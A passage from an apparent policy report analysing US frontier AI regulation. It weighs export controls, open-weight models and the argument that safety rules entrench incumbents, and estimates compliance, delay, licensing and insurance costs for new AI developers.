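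Amodei thought DeepSeek's costs fit this trend and its results were close to those of American models seven to ten months older. The company reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. He guessed that the major American companies had no more than two or three times as many, so DeepSeek was not yet severely short of chips. But he expected that AI surpassing almost all humans would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would need millions of chips. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but could hardly hide $10 billion or $100 billion, so good enforcement could determine whether only the United States and its allies had such systems.

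Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that chips and the tools to make them were the most significant factor Washington could control. China has the advantage in electricity. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. But the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and manufacturers probably made about a hundred times as many of them. China also could not legally buy the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Chhabra praised the administration for withholding Nvidia's Blackwell chips and urged it not to allow sales of the slightly weaker H200. Six days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China.

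Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in export controls. The controls still appeal to anyone who wants both safety and a lead, because they slow China without slowing American developers' research. Some safety advocates support them but dislike the reasoning that often accompanies them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial framing makes good outcomes less likely. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who believe both American camps want to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down.

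The camps differ over how to use the lead. Trump treats winning as a form of protection, whereas Amodei wants to spend some of the time making models safer. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If the lead were still only seven to ten months, a year's delay would use it up, so his plan would need chip controls to widen the gap or China to slow down as well. Qi notes that Amodei told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused.

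### American open-weight models

This camp also supports American open-source AI. In early September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to promote the adoption of American open-source models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 15 September, Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms distill from closed American models and that more open-source AI in the United States is key to pushing back (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

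In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sees two ways to win the AI race: build the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or reach superintelligence first. He thinks China is already ahead in open-weight models. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese family of models, three billion times in six months, and he expects China to gain leverage as developing countries adopt its technology. He argues that slowing down in such a race would be "painful self-sabotage".

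Leavy argues that Amodei's plan threatens open-weight models because it calls for tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a dangerous model. He is right about withdrawal, but testing is less of an obstacle, since even the tiered licence the senators proposed in 2024 could have accommodated open release.

Good American open-weight models would help new companies but do less for security or competition with China. Chhabra also wants other countries to adopt American AI, but on American chips in American data centres. A developer that publishes its weights cannot insist on that, and Chinese companies could study and adapt the model directly instead of distilling it. Users can also strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model, as they can from a Chinese one.

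### What the conclusion depends on

Even if all the premises are true, they do not justify rejecting every safeguard. Suppose the United States leads by L months, and a rule delays American developers by D months and Chinese developers by R months. The American lead is then L − D + R months, so China moves ahead only if D is greater than L + R.

If the United States had a six-month lead, an audit that delayed one model by three weeks would leave it more than five months ahead. A rule that slowed American research by a fifth would shrink the lead by 0.2 months every month and erase it in two and a half years. If the same rule also stopped enough theft and distillation to slow Chinese developers by a fifth, the lead would not shrink.

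A rule's effect also depends on which activity it delays. A developer waiting for permission to release a model can still use it for its own research, and the government might use it for defence, so the wait would reduce sales and foreign use more than capability. A limit on training or on automated AI research would reduce capability directly.

Those who put the lead first can reply that staying slightly ahead is not enough if automated AI research would magnify a loss of even a few weeks. But the size of the lead, the time a given safeguard takes and its effect on Chinese developers are all empirical questions, and Trump's December 2025 order contains no figures for any of them.

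## The case that safety rules protect established companies

In his December 2025 order, Trump also argued that conflicting state laws are especially hard on start-ups. Some people go further and argue that safety rules protect the industry's leading companies, and that those companies support the rules for this reason. If they are right, the public could lose the competitors most likely to challenge OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and get little safety in return.

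### Why a company might want to be regulated

In his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler proposed that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise to influence a law, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to use it to keep newcomers out.

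Suppose a city allows only 1,000 taxis and keeps that limit as its population doubles. Licence holders can then charge more, which gives them a stronger reason to attend the licensing board's hearings than a passenger who pays an extra dollar a ride. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated companies instead of the public.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains why a company might support a rule that raises its own costs without banning any competitor. The company can still profit if the rule raises its competitors' costs more. Suppose a large company and several small ones sell the same product for $100, and a new rule adds $5 per unit to the large company's costs and $15 to the small ones'. If the small companies' higher costs push the price up to $112, the large company earns $7 more per unit. If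 the price rises only to $103, it earns $2 less, so the strategy works only when the price rises by more than the company's own costs.

In AI, Stigler's theory suggests that incumbents would seek licensing requirements, while Salop and Scheffman's could also explain support for audits and paperwork. Such rules could particularly harm open-weight developers. If developers had to monitor users and withdraw dangerous models, a company that runs its model on its own servers would need some staff time to comply, but other companies would be unable to publish their weights at all.

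### Who makes this argument

Founders complain mostly about confusing laws and slow access to new models. Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* describes a roundtable on 3 June 2026 at which Josh Schwartz of Phaselaw said it was nearly impossible to comply with every privacy law that applied to a company. Dmitri Mirakyan of Creed said he saw people trying to use regulation "to create a wider barrier of entry". Mehdi Jamei of Veris AI wanted start-ups to get access to frontier models before the public.

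Jamei's request is the most relevant to security. When a developer offers a dangerous model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos, a small company outside that group must compete without it. Schwartz was talking about privacy law, not frontier safety. The American Innovators Network, which represents what it calls "little tech", sponsored the event, so the guests may not be a fair sample of founders.

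Investors and advisers make a similar case on behalf of small companies. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz fund a political network that believes regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Their venture capital firm backs start-ups, so their profits depend on young companies growing. James Richardson and Eric Tanenblatt of the law firm Dentons wrote in Fortune in January 2026 that state legislators had "built a moat around incumbents while crushing the startups that might challenge them". They argued that large companies have compliance departments bigger than entire start-ups. But their examples were hiring tools, privacy rules and a self-driving company, none of which a frontier safety law would cover.

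In October 2023, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two prominent AI researchers who favor open research, accused leading companies of stirring up fear of AI to obtain rules that would hurt open-source competitors. Both have had commercial ties of their own. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving away the weights of its Llama models. Ng sits on Amazon's board, as DeepLearning.AI, the education company he founded, disclosed in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

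Critics of corporate power also fear regulatory capture, but they want stronger rules. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) accused Anthropic of "trying to write its own laws" and called its draft federal bill a bad joke. He worries that the leading companies will obtain a law too weak to restrain them, whereas Andreessen and Horowitz worry that a law will be too burdensome for small companies.

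### Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known version of this charge on 14 October 2025. Replying to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for what he called a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Anthropic was the only major AI company openly backing California's SB 53, according to The Decoder.

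Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, the company's chief executive replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of them. Reid Hoffman, an investor and co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

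The point about customers answers only part of the charge, because the theory of raising rivals' costs concerns start-ups that train competing models, not those that build products such as legal assistants on Claude. The exemption is a better answer, but it is narrower than Amodei suggested. SB 53 still requires some disclosures from smaller companies that train models above the compute threshold. Lawfare notes that start-ups also contest his account of the exemptions. A company that is exempt when it starts could lose the exemption just as it becomes a serious competitor.

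The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Amodei replied that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that slowed frontier companies and helped smaller ones. Sacks then wrote that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences, and that models would wait in long queues for approval. He added that Amodei considered frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies considered it "too powerful to centralize".

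According to Ma (2026) in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Amodei had conceded in his post that AI tends to concentrate power, but he blamed the computing resources it needs, not regulation. He supported a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, and said good rules could leave room for open-weight models. If hardware costs already exclude nearly everyone, a safety rule can exclude few others. But when so few newcomers can afford the hardware, discouraging any one of them matters more to competition.

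Kahn sided with Amodei. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules that large chains probably find easier to follow. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier model costs to train. He also drew a closer comparison with the car industry, which he accepted is somewhat concentrated, though he said regulation is not the main reason.

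### What an endorsement proves

People who suspect capture often point to Altman's request in May 2023 for an agency that would license advanced AI development. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier and was ahead of most competitors. A licensing system might have held back companies that had not yet trained a comparable model, as Stigler's theory would predict. However, OpenAI also said that month that companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold should not need licences or audits.

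By June 2026, OpenAI was instead proposing, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a model, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release without penalty. OpenAI also wanted federal law to preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. A company that wanted a regulator to keep out competitors would have little reason to deny it the power to block models. The proposal does fit a different commercial motive, replacing several state laws with one predictable federal law.

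Anthropic's involvement in legislation has drawn the same suspicion. It helped shape the SB 53 exemption, and in the autumn of 2026 it circulated its own federal bill in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the head of its federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see its ideas in legislative form. The blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes and criticises his explanation (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company that drafts a law can choose duties it already meets, so critics have good reason to read the text closely.

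But a company's support for a rule is weak evidence that it wants to exclude rivals, because it might have other reasons. Its executives might fear a disaster. They might want to spend more on safety without losing to a competitor that spends less, as in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. They might also prefer a mild law now to a harsh one after an accident.

Suppose a company that wants to exclude rivals has an 80 percent chance of endorsing a certain audit law, and a company without that motive has a 60 percent chance. Someone who initially thought a company was equally likely to have or lack the motive should, after seeing it endorse the law, think there is only a 57 percent chance that it wants to exclude rivals. The endorsement would be much stronger evidence if companies without that motive rarely supported such laws.

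A company's motives for supporting a safety rule also don't determine the rule's effects. A company could sincerely support a rule that drives out small competitors, or cynically support one that prevents a catastrophe. Lawmakers mainly need to know what the rule would do. The company's motives matter most when lawmakers rely on its advice.

### Lobbying and election money

If safety rules generally protected established companies, those companies should generally want them, but many have spent heavily to oppose them. Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying, Alphabet $5.3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according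 to Issue One, a group that tracks money in politics. Meta again spent the most among large technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

These totals do not show whether a company lobbied for or against a safety rule. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, among other subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Election spending is more informative. Meta set aside $65 million to elect AI-friendly state officials in 2026.

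In congressional races, most of the industry's money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The Leading the Future network supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

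The rival Public First network wants stronger safeguards. According to Gage, Anthropic has given $40 million to an associated non-profit, and Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred its own donations from being spent on elections.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. If OpenAI's president had thought laws like RAISE protected OpenAI from competition, he would have had little reason to help fund a campaign against Bores.

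However, the spending suggests that the industry is divided over rules. Gage puts super PAC spending at $44.4 million for groups favouring stronger rules and $27.9 million for those favouring lighter ones. According to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026), Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. The companies also disagree over particular bills. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic disagrees with other large companies over a Massachusetts proposal that would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months.

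All this counts against the claim that the industry as a whole uses safety rules to exclude rivals. It does not rule out a narrower claim about Anthropic, which could gain from a rule that costs its competitors, including large ones, more than it costs Anthropic. For example, if Anthropic already did most of what an audit required, the audit would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

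### When companies want weak rules

The reaction to Anthropic's draft bill suggests another kind of capture, in which a company weakens the rules it would have to follow. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised revisions after safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) thought the bill read like the company's business interests "winning out" over its safety concerns. He considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that it would prevent stronger rules later. This criticism is hard to reconcile with Sacks's, because a company trying to burden its rivals would want a demanding law.

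*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models how a company can satisfy a rule while doing little for safety. An AI vendor chooses how open to be to auditors and how much to spend on preventing harm. The vendor provides only the minimum openness that customers require, and it prevents harm only as far as it expects someone to find evidence against it and penalize it. Customers who can't easily switch vendors gain less from monitoring, so they monitor less, which gives the vendor less reason to prevent harm.

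In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the vendor does nothing, and society would do best to prevent it entirely. When switching vendors is difficult and nobody audits the vendor independently, the chance falls only to 37 percent. Easier switching reduces it to 27 percent, and adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. The numbers are illustrative, but the model shows how a large company could support a disclosure law and still oppose independent audits.

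### What would tell the explanations apart

One way to test whether a company supports a safety rule in order to exclude rivals is to ask whether it would still support the rule if the burden on them were removed. Suppose Congress offered to pay for small developers' audits. A company that wanted to exclude those developers would lose its main reason for supporting an audit requirement, while a company worried about accidents would want the audits just as much. Anthropic's support for exempting smaller companies is evidence against an exclusionary motive, but only modest evidence, because few companies with less than $500 million in revenue can afford to compete at the frontier. A stronger test would be how Anthropic or OpenAI responded if a well-funded new rival asked for an extra year to comply.

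Share prices could also provide evidence, because Salop and Scheffman's theory requires the rule to increase the large company's profits. If a strict safety law passed unexpectedly and leading developers' shares rose relative to the market, that would suggest investors expected less competition. If the shares fell, investors probably expected compliance to cost more than any advantage over rivals was worth. Internal documents would give the most direct evidence of motive, especially if executives had discussed a rule's effect on particular competitors.

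### Fewer rules or rules for the largest companies

People who fear capture disagree about the remedy. Sacks opposes a new agency, and Leading the Future wants light national rules in place of state ones. The argument for doing less is that a regulator can be captured later even if the original law was fair. The regulator might depend on large developers for expertise, or lower its threshold until the rules covered smaller ones.

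Critics of corporate power reply that the same few companies will dominate AI even without safety rules, because they own the computing power. Gage calls some of these critics AI populists and says they believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology. Two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against ten candidates in the November election, and all ten lost. Gage warns that the groups' spending may have made little difference, because most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

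A rule that applies only to the largest companies would remove the mechanism Salop and Scheffman described. A large company is worse off if its costs rise by $5 a unit while its rivals pay nothing extra. Amodei says he wants rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, so on this point he is closer to the critics of corporate power than to Sacks. Merchant still rejects Anthropic's bill because he does not trust an AI company to write the law that governs it.

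## How a safety rule can keep a new developer out

Whatever a company's motives for supporting a safety rule, the rule shields that company from new competition only if it deters someone who would otherwise have entered the market. A new company will enter if it expects to earn more from sales than it will spend on building its product and complying with the rules. For example, a new laboratory that expected to earn $1.2 billion from a model that costs $1 billion to build would still enter if compliance cost $5 million, because its expected gain would fall only from $200 million to $195 million. The same $5 million would stop a laboratory that expected to earn only $1.003 billion. A compliance cost this small therefore excludes only projects that were barely worth starting, but a large one can exclude good projects too.

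The effect also depends on whether the new company trains its own frontier model, adapts an open-weight one, or builds products on a model that another company runs. Frontier laws mostly don't cover companies that only build products. Under New York's RAISE Act as amended, a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on other developers' models is not a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Coverage is less certain for companies that adapt models. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied to anyone who used more than $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations to further train a model that the bill already covered, according to O'Keefe and Frazier's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Even a company outside a law's scope can be harmed if the model it rents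 becomes more expensive, is released late, or is offered only to other customers.

### Fixed compliance cost

Suppose that writing a safety framework, testing a model and keeping records cost a developer of any size $5 million a year. A company with $20 million in annual revenue would spend 25 percent of it on these tasks, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.01 percent.

Revenue is a poor measure of what a new frontier laboratory can afford, though, because investors pay most of its bills before it has many customers. If the company earning $20 million also has a development budget of $1 billion, a $5 million compliance cost takes 0.5 percent of that budget. The same cost would take half the budget of a company spending $10 million to adapt an open-weight model. Fixed costs are most dangerous to companies like the second one, if the rule covers them.

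Published estimates of the cost of complying with frontier rules are mostly well below $5 million. The most detailed is in The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which covers the duties the European Parliament wanted to impose on general-purpose models. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the analysis estimates €362,500 for internal testing, assuming five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries. It adds about €101,000 for an outside evaluation and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total is about €824,000, or 1.34 percent of the investment needed to build the model. At 10^26 operations, compliance costs rise to only about €1.4 million while the investment rises to almost €2 billion, so the share falls to 0.07 percent.

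Those percentages are low partly because The Future Society counted buying the chips as part of the investment. O'Keefe and Frazier estimated that training with 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. For a laboratory that rented its chips and paid that much, a compliance bill of €1.4 million would be about 1.5 percent of the training cost. The Future Society also favoured stricter rules than negotiators were then considering, and it called its calculations back-of-the-envelope. Still, even if compliance cost ten times its estimate, the bill would be a small part of a frontier developer's budget.

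The final EU law differs from the Parliament's draft. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. The EU presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission estimates that training at this scale costs tens of millions of euros. The heavier EU duties can therefore apply to much smaller developers than the American laws cover.

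The best-known compliance estimates for New York's RAISE Act come from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several leading chatbots to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000. The chatbots read the bill before lawmakers removed its requirement for regular outside audits, and their hours would not include an auditor's fee. Rinehart took the wide range as a sign that nobody could predict the real cost, but it might equally show that chatbots are bad at this task.

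AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* applies the same method to the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule for developers of powerful models. Officials estimated that compliance would take 333 hours in the first year. Claude's estimate was 1,140 hours, Grok's was 380 and ChatGPT's was 280. AEI concluded that official estimates are systematically too low, but ChatGPT's first-year estimate was below the official one.

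The cost of complying with SB 53 is harder to estimate. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis lists possible costs to the state, such as running a public computing cluster and enforcing whistleblower protections, which don't help a company estimate its own costs. The law's main duty, to write, follow and publish a safety framework, applies only to developers above its compute and revenue thresholds, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that lawmakers left out the annual independent audits that SB 1047 would have required. SB 53 should therefore cost a developer less than the bill that Rinehart's chatbots read.

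### Delay before release

Waiting can cost a new laboratory much more than paperwork. In another illustrative case, a regulator holds a laboratory's model for three months while the laboratory spends $10 million a month on staff and computing. The total is $30 million, six times the $5 million compliance bill. The true loss could be smaller, because some of that money still pays for useful research on the next model, or larger, because the laboratory also loses any income it would have earned from sales.

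An established company can keep selling its older models during a review, but a newcomer whose only model is under review has nothing to sell. The model also loses value as competitors catch up. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. If a laboratory finished a closed model that matched the best available and then waited three months to release it, it would have about one month to sell the model before anyone could download a comparable one.

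Some rules would directly delay the release of open-weight models. O'Keefe and Frazier discuss a hypothetical "adaptation buffer", which would require a frontier developer to wait six months before distributing the weights of its most advanced model, to give society time to prepare. If every leading open-weight developer had to wait that long, the four-month gap could grow to ten months, and companies that adapt such models would have to compete using much older technology.

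New York's law does not make a developer wait to release a model, because the developer may publish its transparency report on the day of release. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before release, which could cause a delay. The length of that delay would matter more to a new laboratory than the cost of filling in the application.

Making a model safer can cost far more than documenting that it is safe, as a voluntary delay at Anthropic illustrates. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company's next model would slip by at least six weeks, to January. He could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and more than 100 staff were moving to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s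 next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). If each of them costs $400,000 a year, six weeks of their time costs about $4.6 million, around three times what The Future Society expected a developer to spend on compliance for an entire model at 10^26 operations.

Yet Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors apparently did not expect the delay to hurt the business much, although they may have been reacting to something else in the announcement. Anthropic had popular models on sale throughout, so a start-up could not count on its investors being as calm.

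### Official discretion over approval

If an official can refuse approval, a new company faces a risk it cannot budget for. The laboratory that expects to earn $1.2 billion must spend $1 billion on its model before anyone can judge the model's safety. If it thinks it has an 80 percent chance of approval, its expected earnings fall to $960 million, less than the model costs, so it does not enter. An established company that knows the regulator well might put its chances at 95 percent, expect $1.14 billion and go ahead. In this illustration, the risk of refusal costs the newcomer $240 million in expected earnings, 48 times the $5 million compliance bill.

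The main victim would be a rival frontier laboratory, which has the most money at stake before the decision. Officials could also use their discretion earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a plan in which governments would make access to the newest chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme. It also claims that compliance would be a small fraction of development cost, because organisations with enough computing power can usually afford scrutiny. That may be true of the paperwork, but needing an official's consent to get chips is a larger problem for a company, even if the decision comes before it has spent much.

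Vague legal duties produce a milder form of the same uncertainty. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it unclear what that means in practice. The EU's voluntary code of practice describes acceptable procedures. Regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the law, so it has less administrative work and more legal certainty than one that proves compliance another way. New York's RAISE Act lets regulators write detailed rules, whereas California relies on recommendations to its legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A new developer therefore cannot tell from New York's statute alone what the state will eventually require.

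The most widely repeated figure about AI compliance costs comes from PerceptIn, a maker of small self-driving vehicles, founded in California in 2016, that struggled with official discretion. Richardson and Tanenblatt opened their Fortune article with the company, writing that it had budgeted $10,000 to navigate "America's artificial intelligence regulations", spent more than $344,000 per deployment and later went out of business.

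Both sums come from Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, an article based on first-hand experience with the company. The $10,000 was the budget for a single pilot in a European city, where PerceptIn expected to need 20 working days to satisfy officials. The company had to prepare a plan for 40 risk scenarios, which took 400 working days and cost $200,000. The $344,000 is the company's average compliance cost per deployment project, compared with about $150,000 for research and development.

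All three cases in the article took place outside the United States. In China, PerceptIn found no detailed testing standards, so it designed its own tests and spent $25,000 a month simulating real conditions. In Japan, it spent more than 24 months and $500,000 on preparation, promotion and marketing to win the transport ministry's confidence. The article counts this marketing as a compliance cost because its purpose was to obtain a permit.

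Spending twenty times the budget on the European pilot was still a serious problem for a small company, and it is good evidence that unpredictable official demands can overwhelm a start-up. But PerceptIn put vehicles on public roads and had to persuade local officials in each place, while a developer covered by SB 53 can offer the same model throughout the state once it has published a framework. PerceptIn's experience is therefore poor evidence of what it costs to comply with a frontier safety law.

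Richardson and Tanenblatt also cite a simulation from the same article, based on assumed figures, in which a 200 percent increase in fixed compliance costs lowers a start-up's operating margin from 13 percent to minus 7 percent. If tripling these costs lowers the margin by 20 percentage points, they must already have taken 10 percent of revenue. The result therefore depends on the share of revenue the start-up was already spending on compliance.

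### Liability and insurance

Developers might also be liable for harm that their models cause. A company can lose only what it owns, so a huge judgment threatens a rich company more than a poor one. Liability alone could therefore give a new laboratory an advantage. O'Keefe and Frazier add that liability encourages each company to find the most effective way to reduce harm, which may suit a small developer better than required procedures.

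Compulsory insurance would reverse that advantage. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage would have an expected damage of $1 million a year, but an insurer with no history of similar claims might charge several times that or refuse cover. If the law allowed it, a company earning $50 billion could cover the damage from its own reserves. A new laboratory would have to pay the insurer's price or stay out of the market. An open-weight developer might find cover especially hard to buy because it can't withdraw its model or monitor how people use it. Product builders would need insurance mainly if their customers insisted on it, and usually for a narrower set of harms.

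Fines can also burden small companies more than large ones. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and RAISE allows $3 million for repeat violations. A $1 million fine is 5 percent of revenue for a company earning $20 million and 0.002 percent for one earning $50 billion. SB 1047 would have set much harsher fines, but they would have grown with the developer's spending. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, so the first fine for a model trained with $100 million of computing could have reached $10 million.

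### Restricted access to the strongest models

A safety measure can also limit who may use a model, and this affects product builders most. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. Mythos could exploit such flaws so well that Anthropic had a strong security reason not to sell it to everyone.

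The programme put companies outside it at a competitive disadvantage. A small cybersecurity company, for example, might lose customers to a larger one with access to Mythos. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The widest gap in access therefore lasted about two months, although security companies may have needed the abilities that the safeguards still blocked.

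In November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei explained that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause like this does not favour large customers over small ones if every outside customer waits equally, but it would if Anthropic shared new models with a few trusted companies in the meantime.

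AI laboratories also compete with their own customers. A laboratory that withheld its best model from customers but used it in its own coding product would gain an advantage over start-ups selling similar tools. Annual spending on laboratories' coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion within a year, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). The growth in the rest of the market suggests that independent companies can still prosper when they have access to good models.

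Founders at the June roundtable reported by Axios feared that regulators would give large companies frontier models first, but Anthropic itself chose who received Mythos. Most safety thresholds, whether in laws or in companies' own frameworks, determine what a developer must do as its models become more capable, and have little bearing on who may obtain them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes filling this gap by using the same thresholds and tests to assign models to tiers of access. Published criteria could help a small security company if they were based on its safeguards and need for the model, but could hurt it if they were based on its size.

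Companies that cannot get a closed model can use an open-weight one instead, which would put them about four months behind, based on the lag Epoch AI measured. That delay may hardly matter to a start-up selling a customer-service tool, but a start-up that defends networks against attackers using the newest models may not be able to wait.

### Barriers that exist without regulation

A new frontier laboratory would face very high costs even without safety laws. In The Future Society's 2023 estimates for a model trained with 10^26 operations, compliance costs are small compared with these other costs.

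| Item | Estimated cost (€ million) | Share of investment |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI chips | 1,360 | 68% |
| Other hardware | 583 | 29% |
| Staff for one year | 41 | 2% |
| Energy | 9 | 0.4% |
| Compliance with the Parliament's draft | 1.4 | 0.07% |

Compliance costs about a sixth as much as the electricity. In December 2023, The Future Society counted only six private companies that had trained a model above 10^24 operations, and none above 10^26. The American frontier laws did not exist yet, so regulation cannot explain why there were so few.

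A laboratory can rent chips instead of buying them, but it may have to rent from a competitor. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity that even OpenAI and Anthropic use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains.

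The leading laboratories still leave much of the world's computing capacity to others, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* warns that they may take a much larger share within a few years. Epoch AI also estimates that demand for the output of AI models is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A newcomer may then be unable to buy the chips it needs at a price it can afford, whatever it spends on compliance.

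Staff account for a larger share of a smaller developer's costs. The Future Society assumed that staff would cost €41 million a year regardless of the model's size, and that amount is about two-thirds of the investment at 10^24 operations. An established company also has an advantage in data. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues that AI systems often improve as people use them, so a company with many users can learn from those users and attract more. He also points out that a model is expensive to develop but cheap to offer to additional customers. This favors the company that can spread its development costs over the most sales.

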